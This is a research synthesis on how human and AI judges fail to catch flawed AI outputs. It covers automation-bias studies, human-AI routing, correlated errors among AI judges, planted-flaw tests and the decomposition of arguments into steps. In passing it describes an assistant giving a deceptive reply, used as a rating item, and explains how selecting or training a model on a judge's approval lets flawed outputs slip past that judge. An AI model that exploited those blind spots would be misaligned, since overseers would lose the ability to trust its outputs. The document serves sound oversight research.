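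In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) asked 48 physicians, 18 of them final-year students, to classify recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. Each heard 40 recordings in four blocks of ten, and half of the recordings were abnormal. The physicians read that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation, but the researchers had set its recommendations to be right 90% of the time in the first block, then 60%, 50% and 0%. In the last block, they also paired each sound with the picture of a different recording as an extra sign of a malfunction.

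The physicians' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. When the AI was good, they would have done better by accepting all its recommendations. When it was bad, they corrected some of its errors but still did worse than physicians working unaided. Only six of the 48 mentioned afterwards that the AI had become less reliable, and only 18 said so when asked directly about changes.

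Half the physicians had to classify each recording before seeing the recommendation, and could change their answer afterward. The researchers expected this to protect them. In the last block, these physicians scored 52%, against 65% for those who saw the recommendation first. That gap is only about 1.7 standard errors, so it is weak evidence that committing to an answer first does harm and no evidence that it helps.

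The physicians' average score of 52%, on recordings that were half normal, probably didn't come from guessing. If they had all been guessing, their scores on ten recordings would have had a standard deviation of about 16 points, but the actual figure was 27. Since every recommendation in that block was wrong, the average seems to combine physicians who mostly overruled the AI with others who mostly gave in to it. The accuracy of their first answers, given before they saw the recommendation, didn't fall significantly over the four blocks. They had already heard and seen the same mismatched recordings when they gave those answers, so the mismatch is unlikely to explain the drop in their final scores. Their confidence in their own answers did fall, and it fell faster than their trust in the AI.

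Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, removed almost all the difficulty from the task. They showed each of 1,339 Greek teachers a piece of student work with a grade of 5 out of 10 and a checklist showing which of the five answers were correct. Some teachers saw work with four correct answers, which deserved an 8, and others saw work with only one, which deserved a 2. The researchers told half the teachers that a colleague had given the grade and the other half that an AI had.

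When the grade was too harsh, teachers who thought it came from a colleague ended up 1.4 points from the fair grade on average, and those who thought it came from an AI ended up 1.6 points away. Adjusting for the teachers' backgrounds put the difference at 0.3 points, or 22% of the colleague group's distance from the fair grade. When the grade was too lenient, the label made no significant difference, although both groups ended up slightly further from the fair grade. Teachers who rated the AI as more competent tended to leave its harsh grades alone. The researchers collected those ratings after the grading, so this is only suggestive evidence about the cause.

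The effect was clearest among teachers who were under 51, had a postgraduate degree or felt confident with technology, though some of the differences between groups could be due to chance. A developer who chooses judges for their familiarity with AI might therefore get people who know more about how the models behave but are less willing to contradict them.

The largest set of experiments measured whether people admit that they don't know, which accuracy doesn't capture. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 people. Participants answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a turtle in an animated feature, and could always decline to answer. The researchers chose details that the model Step 3.5 Flash almost always got wrong.

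In the first experiment, people without the AI declined to answer 36% of the time, and people who could consult it declined 6% of the time. Across the conditions that didn't pay for accuracy, 27.5% of answers were correct without the AI and 9.2% with it. Some people must therefore have given up correct answers they would have reached alone. In the one experiment that recorded confidence, people averaged 30 out of 100 without the AI and 76 with it.

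Three of the experiments paid some participants ten cents for each correct answer and took away ten cents for each wrong one. This made people consult the AI less and raised accuracy when the AI was available, from 10% to 17% in the first of the three. But people with the AI in that experiment still declined to answer only 2% of the time. Under that payment rule, the average person lost about 38 cents over six questions with the AI, compared with 8 cents without it. Someone who declined every question would have lost nothing. In the last experiment, the AI's answer appeared without anyone asking for it, and the results were much the same.

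Advice that is nearly always wrong is an extreme case, and nobody knows how much the effect would shrink if the AI were usually right. When a judge says "I don't know," the developer learns that the output needs someone else's attention. If an assistant stops judges from saying so, the developer could end up with more verdicts but less idea which ones to check.

### Which judges were at chance

Comparing each score with what the judge could have achieved with the least effort separates inability from misplaced trust.

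| Judges | Result | Least-effort result | What it indicates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced readers in Russell and colleagues | 52.5% correct | 50% by guessing | At or very near chance |
| Judges in *The Open Proof Corpus* | 90% correct | 57% by rejecting everything | Far above chance |
| Physicians in Schlicker and colleagues, last block | 58% correct | 0% by accepting the AI's answer | Some ability, partly given up |
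| Teachers in Goulas and colleagues, harsh AI grade | 1.6 points from the fair grade | 3 points by leaving the grade | Bias, with the answer in view |
| Participants in Marcoccia and colleagues, unpaid, with AI | 9% correct | Near 0% by copying the AI | Misled: 27.5% correct without AI |

In these experiments, only the judges of authorship performed close to chance. Judges of soundness may be at chance more often than these results suggest, because researchers need ground truth to run the experiments and so choose tasks that somebody can already judge.

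### Five causes and their remedies

A developer whose judges fail a test needs to know why, because a fix for one cause may not help with another. One way to find out is to change one condition, such as the time allowed or whether the AI's answer is visible, and see whether d′ rises.

If judges lack knowledge, the developer needs to train them with feedback or find different judges. Researchers at the Australian National University showed 45 people six blocks of 96 faces, told them which faces were real, and had them rate qualities such as symmetry and memorability. Their average accuracy at recognising AI faces nearly doubled, according to *Scientists Think This Is the Best Way to Detect AI Slop Imagery* (Yildirim, 2026). Because accuracy can't exceed 100%, the average can't have started much above 50%, so these people were probably at or below chance before the training. The researchers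 believe that people already sense that AI faces are more symmetrical and less memorable than real ones, but don't use this when they decide which faces are real. *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* found that a 30-minute lesson also improved analysts' ability to tell real images from AI ones.

Both results concern authorship, where the trainer always knows the right answer. Training judges to assess soundness in the same way requires outputs with known flaws, so it can't teach them to spot a kind of error that nobody knows how to recognise.

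Sometimes the judge has the skill but hasn't seen the evidence. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, gave professional radiologists either an AI's predictions or additional information about the patient's context. The context improved their accuracy on average, but the predictions did not. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of their own observations. This suggests that developers should first try the easier step of showing judges the source documents, test results or data behind an output before adding another opinion about it.

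Lack of time is a different problem, because a judge who could find a flaw in an hour may have only five minutes. *The Shape of Math To Come* (2025) imagines an AI that writes 100 mathematics papers, 99 of them correct. To find the flawed one, a mathematician has to read all 100, and could still miss it if the error is subtle. Making the AI more reliable barely reduces this work, since each paper still needs the same careful reading. The essay favors ten papers that mathematicians can trust completely. A developer can likewise ask for fewer outputs, or for outputs that take less time to check. If judges are no more accurate when given several times as long, time wasn't the main problem.

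Deference to the AI is harder to reduce. Making physicians answer first did not work, and small payments for accuracy helped only a little. In the heart-sound experiment, once the AI had become unreliable, the physicians' first answers were better than the ones they gave after seeing its recommendation. This suggests that a developer could record the first answer and not let the judge replace it, although the judge would then gain nothing from the AI when it is right. Where the source of an output doesn't matter, the developer can also leave off the label that says an AI produced it. Megalokonomou, one of the researchers behind the teacher experiment, argues in Monash Business School's *AI blind spot* that telling people AI can be wrong is not enough, and that training has to show them how and when their own judgment is likely to be wrong. The team is developing such a programme.

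Some experts do not defer to AI. *A randomized crossover study of cardiologist reporting of severe aortic stenosis* found that cardiologists reading heart scans missed 20.6% of cases of a severely narrowed valve. An AI that identified all of those cases made little difference to their reports, especially for the most experienced cardiologists. The radiologists also trusted the AI less than they should have. Warning such judges against relying on AI could make their judgments worse.

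The remaining cause is how outputs are selected before they reach the judge. Suppose a judge catches 70% of flawed answers. A model makes four independent attempts at a problem it can't solve, and submits whichever looks best to that judge. The judge now rejects the answer only if all four attempts look wrong, which happens 0.7⁴ of the time, or 24%. The judge is as skilled as before, but the model no longer submits the flawed answers that are easiest to catch. Training a model on the judge's approval can repeat this kind of selection many times.

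Selecting outputs by a partial check has a similar effect. The judges of *The Open Proof Corpus* found many proofs that reached the right final answer by invalid reasoning. If a developer discards every proof with a wrong answer, the remaining bad proofs all have right answers, so judges can no longer identify them by checking the answer. More expertise or time may help, but the developer can only find out by testing judges on outputs selected the same way as the real ones. Keeping the selector's opinion from the judge also helps. The corpus's judges normally saw an AI-written summary of possible issues, which they said helped them find errors. In experiments where an AI had chosen the best of several proofs, the researchers removed these summaries to avoid compounding one AI's bias with another's.

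## Giving judges AI help and combining human and AI verdicts

A developer whose judges miss too many flaws can give them help from a model, or let them judge alone and then combine their verdicts with a model's. Help takes several forms. A *critique* lists the faults that a critic reports in the output. *Candidate answers* are the model's best guesses at the right verdict, usually with reasons. *Pre-filled subtasks* divide the question into smaller ones and supply the model's answers to most of them. *Raw evidence*, such as search results or patient records, comes without a conclusion. If judges work without help, the developer needs a rule for choosing between the human and AI verdicts on each output. This is called *routing*, or *hybridisation* in some papers.

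Giving judges AI help and combining human and AI verdicts both rely on people and models making different mistakes. If judges are right only when the AI is also right, the developer could use the AI's verdicts alone.

### Opportunity and risk

*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest test of this kind so far, with 35,613 judgments from 416 online raters on 3,957 items. Some items asked whether an AI's message was deceptive or whether a household robot should refuse a task, and others tested factual or cultural knowledge. The researchers chose tasks on which a screening model scored below 70%, since people can't add much where the AI is nearly always right. Three raters judged each item, and their most common answer counted as the human verdict. The project's leader, Rishub Jain, works at Sampura Research, a nonprofit that aims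 to build better judges by combining people and AI. Former Google DeepMind researchers founded it with an initial $11 million grant.

Without help, the human verdicts were right on 62.5% of items and those of Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 65.3%. To measure what combining them could achieve, the researchers defined two quantities:

opportunity = P(human right and AI wrong)

risk = P(human wrong and AI right)

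People were right and Sonnet was wrong on 12.7% of items (the opportunity), while Sonnet was right and people were wrong on 15.5% (the risk). Someone who always picked the right source, whenever there was one, would score 78.0%, which is Sonnet's accuracy plus the opportunity. The gain from picking this way, compared with relying on the better source alone, is always the smaller of the two quantities. Here that was the opportunity, because Sonnet was more accurate than people. With Gemini 3 Flash in place of Sonnet, opportunity was 13.2% and risk was 14.2%.

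A ceiling of 78% sounds promising, but guessing also creates opportunity. On yes-or-no questions, a coin flip is right on half the items the AI gets wrong. Paired with an AI that is 65.3% accurate, a coin would have an opportunity of 17.4% and a ceiling of 82.7%, higher than the real raters achieved. (Many of the real items had more than two possible answers, so this doesn't mean the raters did worse than a coin.)

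In one of the eight datasets, raters read two replies to a user and chose the one they thought the user had preferred. On the 412 test items, the human verdicts were right 46.1% of the time and Sonnet's 53.4%, and neither figure differs clearly from 50%. At least one of the two was right on 70.4% of items, which is the ceiling for combining them, but two independent coin flips would have a ceiling of 75%. The high ceiling is therefore not evidence that anyone could do the task. The raters may have lacked information they needed, because they didn't see the earlier conversation.

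The robot tasks provide better evidence of real human ability. Human verdicts on them were 84.7% accurate, compared with 78.3% for Sonnet's. Among the shorter tasks that named specific objects and actions, people correctly refused 48 unsafe ones that Sonnet accepted, while Sonnet correctly refused only two that people accepted. People were also stricter, wrongly refusing 15 safe tasks that Sonnet accepted, while Sonnet wrongly refused one that people accepted.

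### What happened when raters saw the AI's answers

Shi and colleagues tested two kinds of AI help. In the first, raters saw up to three candidate answers from Sonnet, each with a short reason. The researchers put the candidates in random order and hid Sonnet's confidence so that raters wouldn't simply choose Sonnet's favourite. In the second, Gemini divided the question into subtasks and filled in the answers it was confident about. Raters could edit these answers. They completed the remaining subtasks themselves and reviewed the final answer.

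Overall accuracy barely moved, from 62.5% without help to 61.7% with candidate answers and 64.5% with subtasks. But the raters' accuracy on the items that Sonnet got wrong fell from 36.7% to 20.6% when they saw its candidates. On the items that Gemini got wrong, it fell from 36.2% to 21.8% when they saw its subtasks. On items the AI got right, accuracy rose by 7.3 and 11.5 points. For Sonnet, the two changes nearly cancel:

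0.653 × 7.3 − 0.347 × 16.1 ≈ −0.8 points.

The candidate answers made little difference to overall accuracy, but opportunity fell from 12.7% to about 7.1%, so the human verdicts lost almost half their value as a check on Sonnet. Raters also caught fewer unsafe plans in the robot tasks. Without help, they refused 89.7% of the detailed unsafe plans, compared with 81.2% with candidate answers and 84.9% with subtasks. With help, they also accepted more of the safe plans, so at least part of the change was a shift towards approval.

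Offering alternatives did little to prevent this. When Sonnet's favourite was wrong but another candidate on the list was right, raters who picked from the list chose the right one only 11% of the time on one of the deception datasets and 16% of the time on the paired replies. They couldn't see which candidate was the favourite, so Sonnet's written reasons may have persuaded them. In one conversation, an AI assistant answered a user's question about eating disorders as if the user were male, then said it had no information about their gender. All three unassisted raters recognised the second message as deceptive. Sonnet's candidates included the correct reading, but two of the three assisted raters chose the other one.

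Raters often had few subtasks left to answer. On the questions about cultural knowledge, Gemini filled in 96% of the subtasks, and in 86.5% of sessions it filled in all of them.

These comparisons are observational, because the researchers ran the assisted and unassisted conditions as separate studies and their records don't establish that they assigned people at random. Only 11 people judged the robot tasks without help, compared with 43 in the subtask condition. Each kind of help also came from a different model, so the results can't show whether one method is better than the other.

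Small differences in data handling can also distort such comparisons. At first, one dataset had about seven responses per question in the unassisted condition and about three in the assisted conditions. Larger panels vote more accurately, so this made working alone look better. On another dataset, the software discarded 25.8% of unassisted answers because of their formatting, but only 0.08% of those given with subtasks. The researchers corrected both problems. The drop in accuracy where the AI was wrong is large, though, and it fits the film-trivia results in the previous section.

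### Showing evidence instead of verdicts

Raters who see only an AI's evidence have to draw their own conclusions. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) tested different forms of AI help for raters checking 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini for factual errors. An AI fact-checker searched the web for each sentence, quoted relevant passages, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. The researchers showed different groups of raters one of nine versions of this output, each with different parts included, and compared them with raters who had no help. They analyzed the 280 sentences on which the fact-checker was least confident.

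When the AI fact-checker was right about a sentence, raters who saw only its search results and quoted passages were right 79.3% of the time, compared with 71.3% for unassisted raters. When it was wrong, they were right 64.0% of the time, compared with 61.5% for unassisted raters, a difference that could be due to chance. Adding the fact-checker's reasoning and verdict raised raters' accuracy to 86% when the verdict was right, but made them significantly less accurate than unassisted raters when it was wrong. Showing the verdict with a confidence score also made raters less accurate when the verdict was wrong. Showing the search results and passages alone was the only form of help that significantly improved overall accuracy, perhaps because a quoted passage can still be useful when the AI has drawn the wrong conclusion from it.

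In a later round, raters from the same pool were more practised, and their unassisted accuracy across all the sentences had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. Evidence no longer helped them on the difficult sentences, and the full output with verdicts and confidence scores made them significantly worse. Developers therefore need to retest a useful form of help as judges gain experience.

AI judges also need evidence. In *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, Ghafouri (2026) planted 416 errors in logs of AI agents working with simulated patient records. For example, an agent might order ten times the right dose or skip a laboratory test that should have come first. Six models judged each flawed log and its correct counterpart separately. Ghafouri scored each model by its catch rate minus its false alarm rate, which is 0 at chance and 1 for a perfect judge.

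When the judges saw only the agent's final answer, they scored about zero on errors that didn't change that answer. No judge could have done better, because the flawed and correct versions looked identical. The judges still flagged 56% of the correct logs, so their catch rate alone would have made them look fairly vigilant. They did better when they could see the agent's actions, and adding the patient records those actions had retrieved raised the score by a further 0.39. Adding the agent's reasoning didn't improve the overall score, and it lowered the score for misreported clinical values by 0.18. Judges who can't read everything should therefore prioritize the records.

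Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), tested candidate answers and subtasks as forms of help on a wider range of questions, from graduate-level science to spotting deception. They gave help only on the questions where the model, GPT-5-mini, was least confident. Seeing the model's two most likely answers raised people's accuracy on these questions from 28.4% to 38.3%, slightly above the model's own 37.7%. Most of the gain came from questions the model got right, where accuracy rose by 17.4 points. Where the model was wrong, accuracy rose by 5.3 points, which was not statistically significant. In the study by Shi and colleagues, help made people less accurate when the model was wrong. That didn't happen here, possibly because the questions were so hard that people rarely answered them correctly without help.

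| Help shown to judges | Change where the AI was right | Change where the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Up to three candidate answers (Shi and colleagues) | +7.3 points | −16.1 points |
| Pre-filled subtasks (Shi and colleagues) | +11.5 points | −14.4 points |
| Two candidate answers, hard questions only (Xu and colleagues) | +17.4 points | +5.3 points, not significant |
| Search results and quoted passages (Jain and colleagues) | +8.0 points | +2.5 points, not significant |
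| The same with reasoning and verdict (Jain and colleagues) | about +15 points | significantly lower |

In the study by Xu and colleagues, subtasks raised accuracy by 25 points on questions about long stories and by 10 points on factual searches, but accuracy was 0% on all three deception datasets. GPT-5-mini had divided up the content of each conversation instead of the question about it. For example, if an AI had been giving gardening advice, the subtasks were about gardening rather than whether the AI was behaving suspiciously, so people could have answered them all correctly without getting any closer to a verdict.

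Critiques fall between evidence and verdicts because they point the judge to a particular place in the output but also assert that something there is wrong. According to Shi and colleagues' summary of earlier work, CriticGPT, a model trained to find bugs in code, improved individual reviewers, but a reviewer and the model together did no better than the model alone. A shared critique can also make judges agree more. In *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026), four people rated a conference submission using the same AI-written critique and gave it 5, 5, 5 and 6. The original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. Four ratings are weak evidence, but a developer who saw such close agreement might mistake them for four independent opinions.

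### Answering when you know and deferring when you don't

In the sandwiching experiment by Bowman and colleagues, people who could talk to a language model scored higher on difficult exam questions than either the people or the model alone. Participants described cross-examining the model. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, reanalysed the transcripts and found that people who got an exam question right had sent the model fewer messages (4.5 on average, against 5.6 for those who got it wrong), and those who sent none did best. This pattern fits a simpler explanation than cross-examination, which is that people answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answer to the rest. It doesn't show that talking to the model did harm, because harder questions probably led to longer conversations.

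That strategy can beat both the person and the model without anyone finding a mistake in the model's reasoning. Suppose a judge knows the answers to a share k of the questions. The model is right on a share a of those questions and a share b of the others. Then

accuracy of the model alone = k × a + (1 − k) × b

accuracy of the pair = k + (1 − k) × b

so the judge adds k × (1 − a). If the judge knows 30% of the answers and the model is right 60% of the time on both kinds of question, the pair scores 72% against the model's 60%. Now suppose a better model is right on 99% of the questions the judge knows and 80% of the others. The model alone scores 85.7% and the pair 86.0%. The judge corrects only about 2% of the model's errors, because nearly all of them are now on questions the judge can't answer.

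The strategy fails on exactly the outputs that need scalable oversight. A high score for the pair is therefore weak evidence about future models unless the judge can also catch errors on questions they couldn't have answered alone. Recchia and colleagues found no link between the number of messages and accuracy on the questions about long stories. The strategy would have been of little use there, since the time limit kept people from reading the whole story.

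They then ran two experiments of their own. In the first, 192 people answered difficult two-choice questions with help from GPT-3.5, which was right 75% of the time on its own. People who could chat freely with it scored 69%, significantly below the model alone. Those who also saw arguments it had written for both answers scored 73%, not significantly different from the model.

The second experiment gave people more time and access to outside sources. The researchers hired 106 freelancers to answer 48 two-choice questions on surgery, contract law, evidence law and Lojban. For each question, participants first stated how likely they thought each answer was. They then read GPT-4's answer, knowing that its answers were "correct most of the time, but not all of the time", and researched the question online for about 20 minutes. Half of them also received a list of questions, written by GPT-4,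 to guide their research.

GPT-4 was right on 75% of the questions. Participants with the research guide scored 73% and those without it scored 74%, so neither group did better than they would have by copying GPT-4's answers. The guide wasn't very good, since experts thought only 39% of its suggestions for the questions GPT-4 got wrong were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

More worryingly, participants in both groups became more confident in GPT-4's answers after looking for evidence, even when the answers were wrong. Their confidence rose less for wrong answers than for right ones, so their research had some value. But many seem to have treated not finding a contradiction as confirmation. One participant wrote of having "no choice but to lean towards the answer AI provided". A non-expert can easily spend 20 minutes on a legal question without finding the exception that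 makes the answer wrong, and reading more pages that don't mention it will make the answer seem more likely to be right.

Recchia and colleagues recommend testing any form of oversight against a judge who simply sees the model's answer, and against accepting that answer every time. Accepting every answer is often harder to beat. They cite a review of 106 experiments in which people and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone. Combining them tended to help when the people were better than the AI and to hurt when the AI was better.

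### Choosing between separate verdicts

Routing avoids the problem of influence, since judges never see the AI's answer. It needs another kind of information, though, because something has to indicate whose verdict to use. Compared with using the AI for everything, the change in accuracy is

P(human chosen, human right, AI wrong) − P(human chosen, human wrong, AI right).

When the AI is the better judge overall, using the human's verdict on randomly chosen items lowers accuracy, because on average it introduces more errors than it corrects. Human verdicts can improve on the AI alone only if they are used on items where people are more likely to be right.

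Jain and colleagues found that their AI fact-checker's confidence was a good enough signal for deciding which sentences to send to people. They ran the fact-checker 50 times on each sentence and measured its confidence as the share of runs that agreed. It was 87.7% accurate over all the sentences, compared with 80.6% for the raters' majority vote. But on the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or lower, it was only 60.5% accurate, while the raters were 71.3% accurate. Sending those sentences to people and keeping the AI's verdict on the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. This figure is probably a little too high, because the researchers chose the 62% threshold using the same sentences.

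When the raters also had the search results and quoted passages, the combined accuracy rose to 91.3%. Some of that gain may have come from practice, because people from the earlier rounds could take part again. In the later round with practised raters, routing without help reached 90.3%.

Xu and colleagues found a much smaller gain. Their best rule raised accuracy from 68.9% for the AI alone to 69.3%, but their study was far too small to distinguish this difference from zero. People were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9% of items, and GPT-5-mini's confidence was a poor guide to which items these were. On the deception datasets, its confidence had an AUROC of about 50%, no better than chance.

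Shi and colleagues tested routing, which chooses between the human and AI verdicts on each item, in 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure and human–AI pairing. For each combination they reported the rule that did best on the test items, which favours routing, but accuracy still averaged 0.3 points below that of the better source alone. Some combinations helped. Across all 3,163 test items, choosing the source with more consistent answers raised accuracy from 67.0% for Sonnet alone to 67.9%, while perfect selection would have reached 79.1%.

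A confidence score can be accurate on average and still be useless for routing. A model that reports 65% confidence on every item, and is right on 65% of them, is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence can't separate the items it got right from those it got wrong. Shi and colleagues found that rescaling the scores improved calibration without necessarily improving this separation. The AUROC was 0.73 for Sonnet's stated confidence, 0.68 for Gemini's, and 0.64 for agreement among the human raters. All three are better than chance, but too weak to recover most of the available corrections.

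The missed corrections were concentrated in the robot tasks and the two deception datasets, where corrections matter most for safety. There, a rule based on consistency and two rules based on the content of the question all missed the same 59% or so of the available human corrections, compared with only 3% or 4% on the other datasets. Sonnet often gave the same wrong answer every time. On unsafe robot tasks, its unanimous answers blocked 39 corrections that people could have made. A rule that calls in people only when the AI is uncertain can't catch errors the AI makes with full confidence, so some confident verdicts should go to people too.

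### Why several AI judges can be worth little more than one

AI verdicts are cheap, so a developer may prefer to ask several models and take a majority vote. But the gains from majority voting depend on independent errors. When the errors of n judges have an average correlation of ρ, the earlier correction for correlated verdicts implies that the panel provides about as much information as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

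independent judges. However many judges the developer adds, this number can't exceed 1/ρ.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured an average correlation of 0.21 among ten AI judges, which makes them worth about 3.5 independent ones. At that correlation, even a thousand judges would be worth fewer than five. The more accurate frontier models they tested had more strongly correlated errors, even when they came from different companies. In up to 28% of their comparisons between two AI systems, one looked significantly better than the other only if the analysis ignored the shared errors. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), a panel of nine models was worth about two independent votes and didn't meaningfully outperform its best member.

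Asking the same model repeatedly is worse still. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, formed juries by sampling one model several times on a benchmark of 419 response pairs designed to mislead judges. For models in the Qwen3 family, the correlation between a model's repeated verdicts was 0.94 to 0.97, so five votes were equivalent to about 1.05 independent votes. The smallest Qwen3 model scored 46.3% alone, 47.5% as a jury of three and 48.2% as a jury of five. Models in the MiniMax family had correlations of 0.66 to 0.71, which made five votes equivalent to less than 1.5 independent votes. Juries that mixed model families also did worse than they would have if their errors had been independent.

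More sophisticated voting recovers little of the loss. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, established weighting methods closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and what independent judges would have achieved, even when the weights were set using the correct answers. In *SLMJury* (2026), a test of small models as judges, the best jury of three was 89.61% accurate, only 0.06 points above the best single judge. Giving better judges more weight can't produce a correct verdict on an item that every judge got wrong.

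Combining judges also helped little with planted clinical errors. Ghafouri's strongest single judge had a discrimination score of 0.81, and combining all six raised it only to about 0.85, because their errors largely overlapped. On some kinds of error, voting did worse than the average judge. The judges caught 49% of misreported clinical values on average, but a majority vote caught only 35%. In an informal review of 40 wrong approvals, nine of the judges' explanations acknowledged that a value contradicted the patient record but still called the agent's work safe, a mistake that adding more votes doesn't fix.

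Adding a different kind of check helped more. Ghafouri's rule-based program checked, for example, whether the agent had used the right patient's record and retrieved the necessary laboratory result. The program caught 71% of the planted errors and a majority of the judges caught 87%, but together they caught 97%. The program found every skipped laboratory test and 70% of the misreported values, while the judges caught wrong codes that it never detected. The study can't show how often the program raises false alarms, because every correct log Ghafouri included had already passed the program's checks. A developer would need the false-alarm rate before relying on the combined catch rate, as with the pooled reviewing tools that Litvak tested.

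Hossain and colleagues recommend using examples with trusted answers to choose a voting method before applying it to new data. The same examples can help determine which judges to combine. A weaker judge whose errors differ from the others' may help more than a second strong judge. But low correlation between judges' errors isn't enough by itself, because a judge who guesses also makes errors that differ from the others'.

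### Does the help raise the catch rate?

To find out whether AI help is worth giving, a developer can run a planted-flaw test, randomly assign judges to work with or without the help, and see whether the help raises the catch rate without raising the false alarm rate.

The developer should report the catch rate separately for flaws that the assistant recognises and flaws that it misses. Suppose an assistant recognises 80% of flaws, and unassisted judges catch 50% of both kinds. With help, they catch 90% of the flaws it recognises and 10% of the others:

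0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 10% = 74%.

That looks like a large improvement over 50%, but the assistant alone would have caught 80%, and the judges now miss nearly all the flaws it misses, though they used to catch half of them. If the assistant's false alarm rate is acceptable, the developer would do better to use its verdicts and have unassisted judges check a sample of what it approves. The test therefore needs to compare the judges alone, the assistant alone, and the judges with the assistant.

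Giving a good assistant's verdicts to judges who start out at chance will raise their accuracy and d′, even if they only copy those verdicts. If they do only copy, the developer is paying them for information the assistant already provides. Evidence that the judges contribute something has to come from the outputs the assistant gets wrong.

Flawed outputs that the assistant misses may be scarce. Detecting a rise in the catch rate from 50% to 60% takes about 390 independent verdicts on flawed outputs in each group. If the assistant recognises 80% of the flaws, only about 78 of each group's 390 verdicts will concern flaws it misses, so the developer should include more of these outputs. The developer can find them by running the assistant on outputs with known answers and keeping those whose flaws it misses.

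Judges' own impressions cannot replace this test. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) describes a new display for reviewing an AI agent's work that sets out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it and felt more confident, but it had no meaningful effect on their accuracy. The time saved may justify using such a display, but the extra confidence could make people less likely to ask for a second check.

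## Breaking an output into parts that judges can check

Decomposition changes the questions that judges answer, whereas assistance gives them more information about the same question. The developer lists the claims or steps that an output rests on, has a judge rule on each one, and combines the rulings into a verdict on the whole. *Fine-Grained Appropriate Reliance* (He, Hemmer and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a claim that combines three statements: the General Agreement on Trade in Services is a treaty, it was created to extend the multilateral trading system to services, and all members of the World Trade Organization are parties to it. The claim is true only if all three statements are, so the natural rule is to reject the whole claim if the judge rejects any of them.

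A model usually draws up the list of parts. *Reasoning-CV* (2025) reports that a faulty split can produce the wrong overall verdict even when every part is judged correctly. This can happen when a compound claim stays on the list as a single item. An error analysis in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) found that models then tend to accept the claim on partial evidence. For example, a model might accept the whole sentence because a document shows that the services agreement is a treaty, without checking who the parties are.

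### Two proposals from 2018

In 2018, Paul Christiano, Buck Shlegeris and Dario Amodei proposed *iterated amplification*, a way to train a model on questions too hard for people to answer directly. A person splits a hard question into easier ones, copies of the current model answer those, and the person combines the answers. The developer then trains the model to give the combined answer by itself. The next round starts with a more capable model, whose copies can take on harder subquestions.

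Jan Leike and colleagues proposed *recursive reward modelling* in the same year. The developer first trains assistants on tasks that people can judge, and the assistants then help people judge a harder task. Someone assessing a novel, for instance, could use one assistant to summarise the plot and another to look for contradictions. Once people can judge the harder task, the developer can train a model on it, and that model can help people judge an even harder one.

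Bowkis and colleagues point out that both proposals assume a single person can judge each part clearly and correctly. A judge who is usually right about each part can still be unreliable about the whole output.

### Twenty steps and one flaw

Suppose each argument has 20 steps, and a flawed argument has exactly one wrong step. A judge checks each step, objecting to a wrong step 70% of the time and to a sound one 5% of the time. The developer rejects an argument if the judge objects to any step.

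If the rulings are independent, a flawed argument gets through only when the judge misses the flaw and raises no false alarm on the other 19 steps. The probability of that is 0.3 × 0.95¹⁹, or 11%, so the developer rejects 89% of flawed arguments. But the developer also rejects 64% of sound arguments, because the judge gets through all 20 steps without a false alarm only 36% of the time (0.95²⁰). In about one in five of the rejected flawed arguments, the judge has missed the flaw and objected only to sound steps, so correcting those steps would leave the flaw in place.

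With a false alarm rate of 1% per step, the developer rejects 75% of flawed arguments and 18% of sound ones. In general, if the judge catches a flawed step with probability c and objects to a sound one with probability f, the catch rate for arguments of n steps exceeds the false alarm rate by

(1 − f)ⁿ⁻¹ × (c − f).

When the judge is at chance on the steps, c equals f and the difference is zero for any number of steps. Decomposition therefore helps only judges who are above chance on the parts.

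Being slightly above chance isn't enough for long outputs, because every added step shrinks the first factor. With a 1% false alarm rate, the difference falls from 57 points at 20 steps to about 26 at 100. To reject no more than 5% of sound 20-step arguments, the judge must object to no more than about one sound step in 390. Splitting an output more finely helps only if the parts become easier to judge by enough to outweigh the extra chances of a false alarm.

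The calculation somewhat overstates the problem if false alarms cluster. A judge whose false alarms all fall in a few odd-looking but sound arguments will reject fewer than 64% of sound arguments. Debate avoids checking every step by letting an opponent choose which one the judge examines.

### A second look at every objection

A developer can also have another judge check each objection before acting on it. At a 5% false alarm rate, a sound 20-step argument draws one objection on average, so this adds about one check to the original 20. If the second judge upholds 90% of the correct objections and 20% of the false alarms, the two judges together catch a flawed step 63% of the time and object to a sound one 1% of the time.

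| Check on each step | Flawed arguments rejected | Sound arguments rejected | d′ for the whole argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% catch rate, 5% false alarm rate | 89% | 64% | 0.8 |
| 70% catch rate, 1% false alarm rate | 75% | 18% | 1.6 |
| The first row with a second look | 69% | 18% | 1.4 |

In *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026) tested a version of this with AI judges on mathematical solutions. A model looked for errors in the whole solution, then in each half, then in each quarter, always with the full text in view. The same model then judged each suspected error 16 times, classing it as imaginary, minor or fatal. They rejected a solution if the share of "fatal" verdicts on any one suspected error passed a threshold. For comparison, they had the model judge each whole solution 16 times and used the share of rejections.

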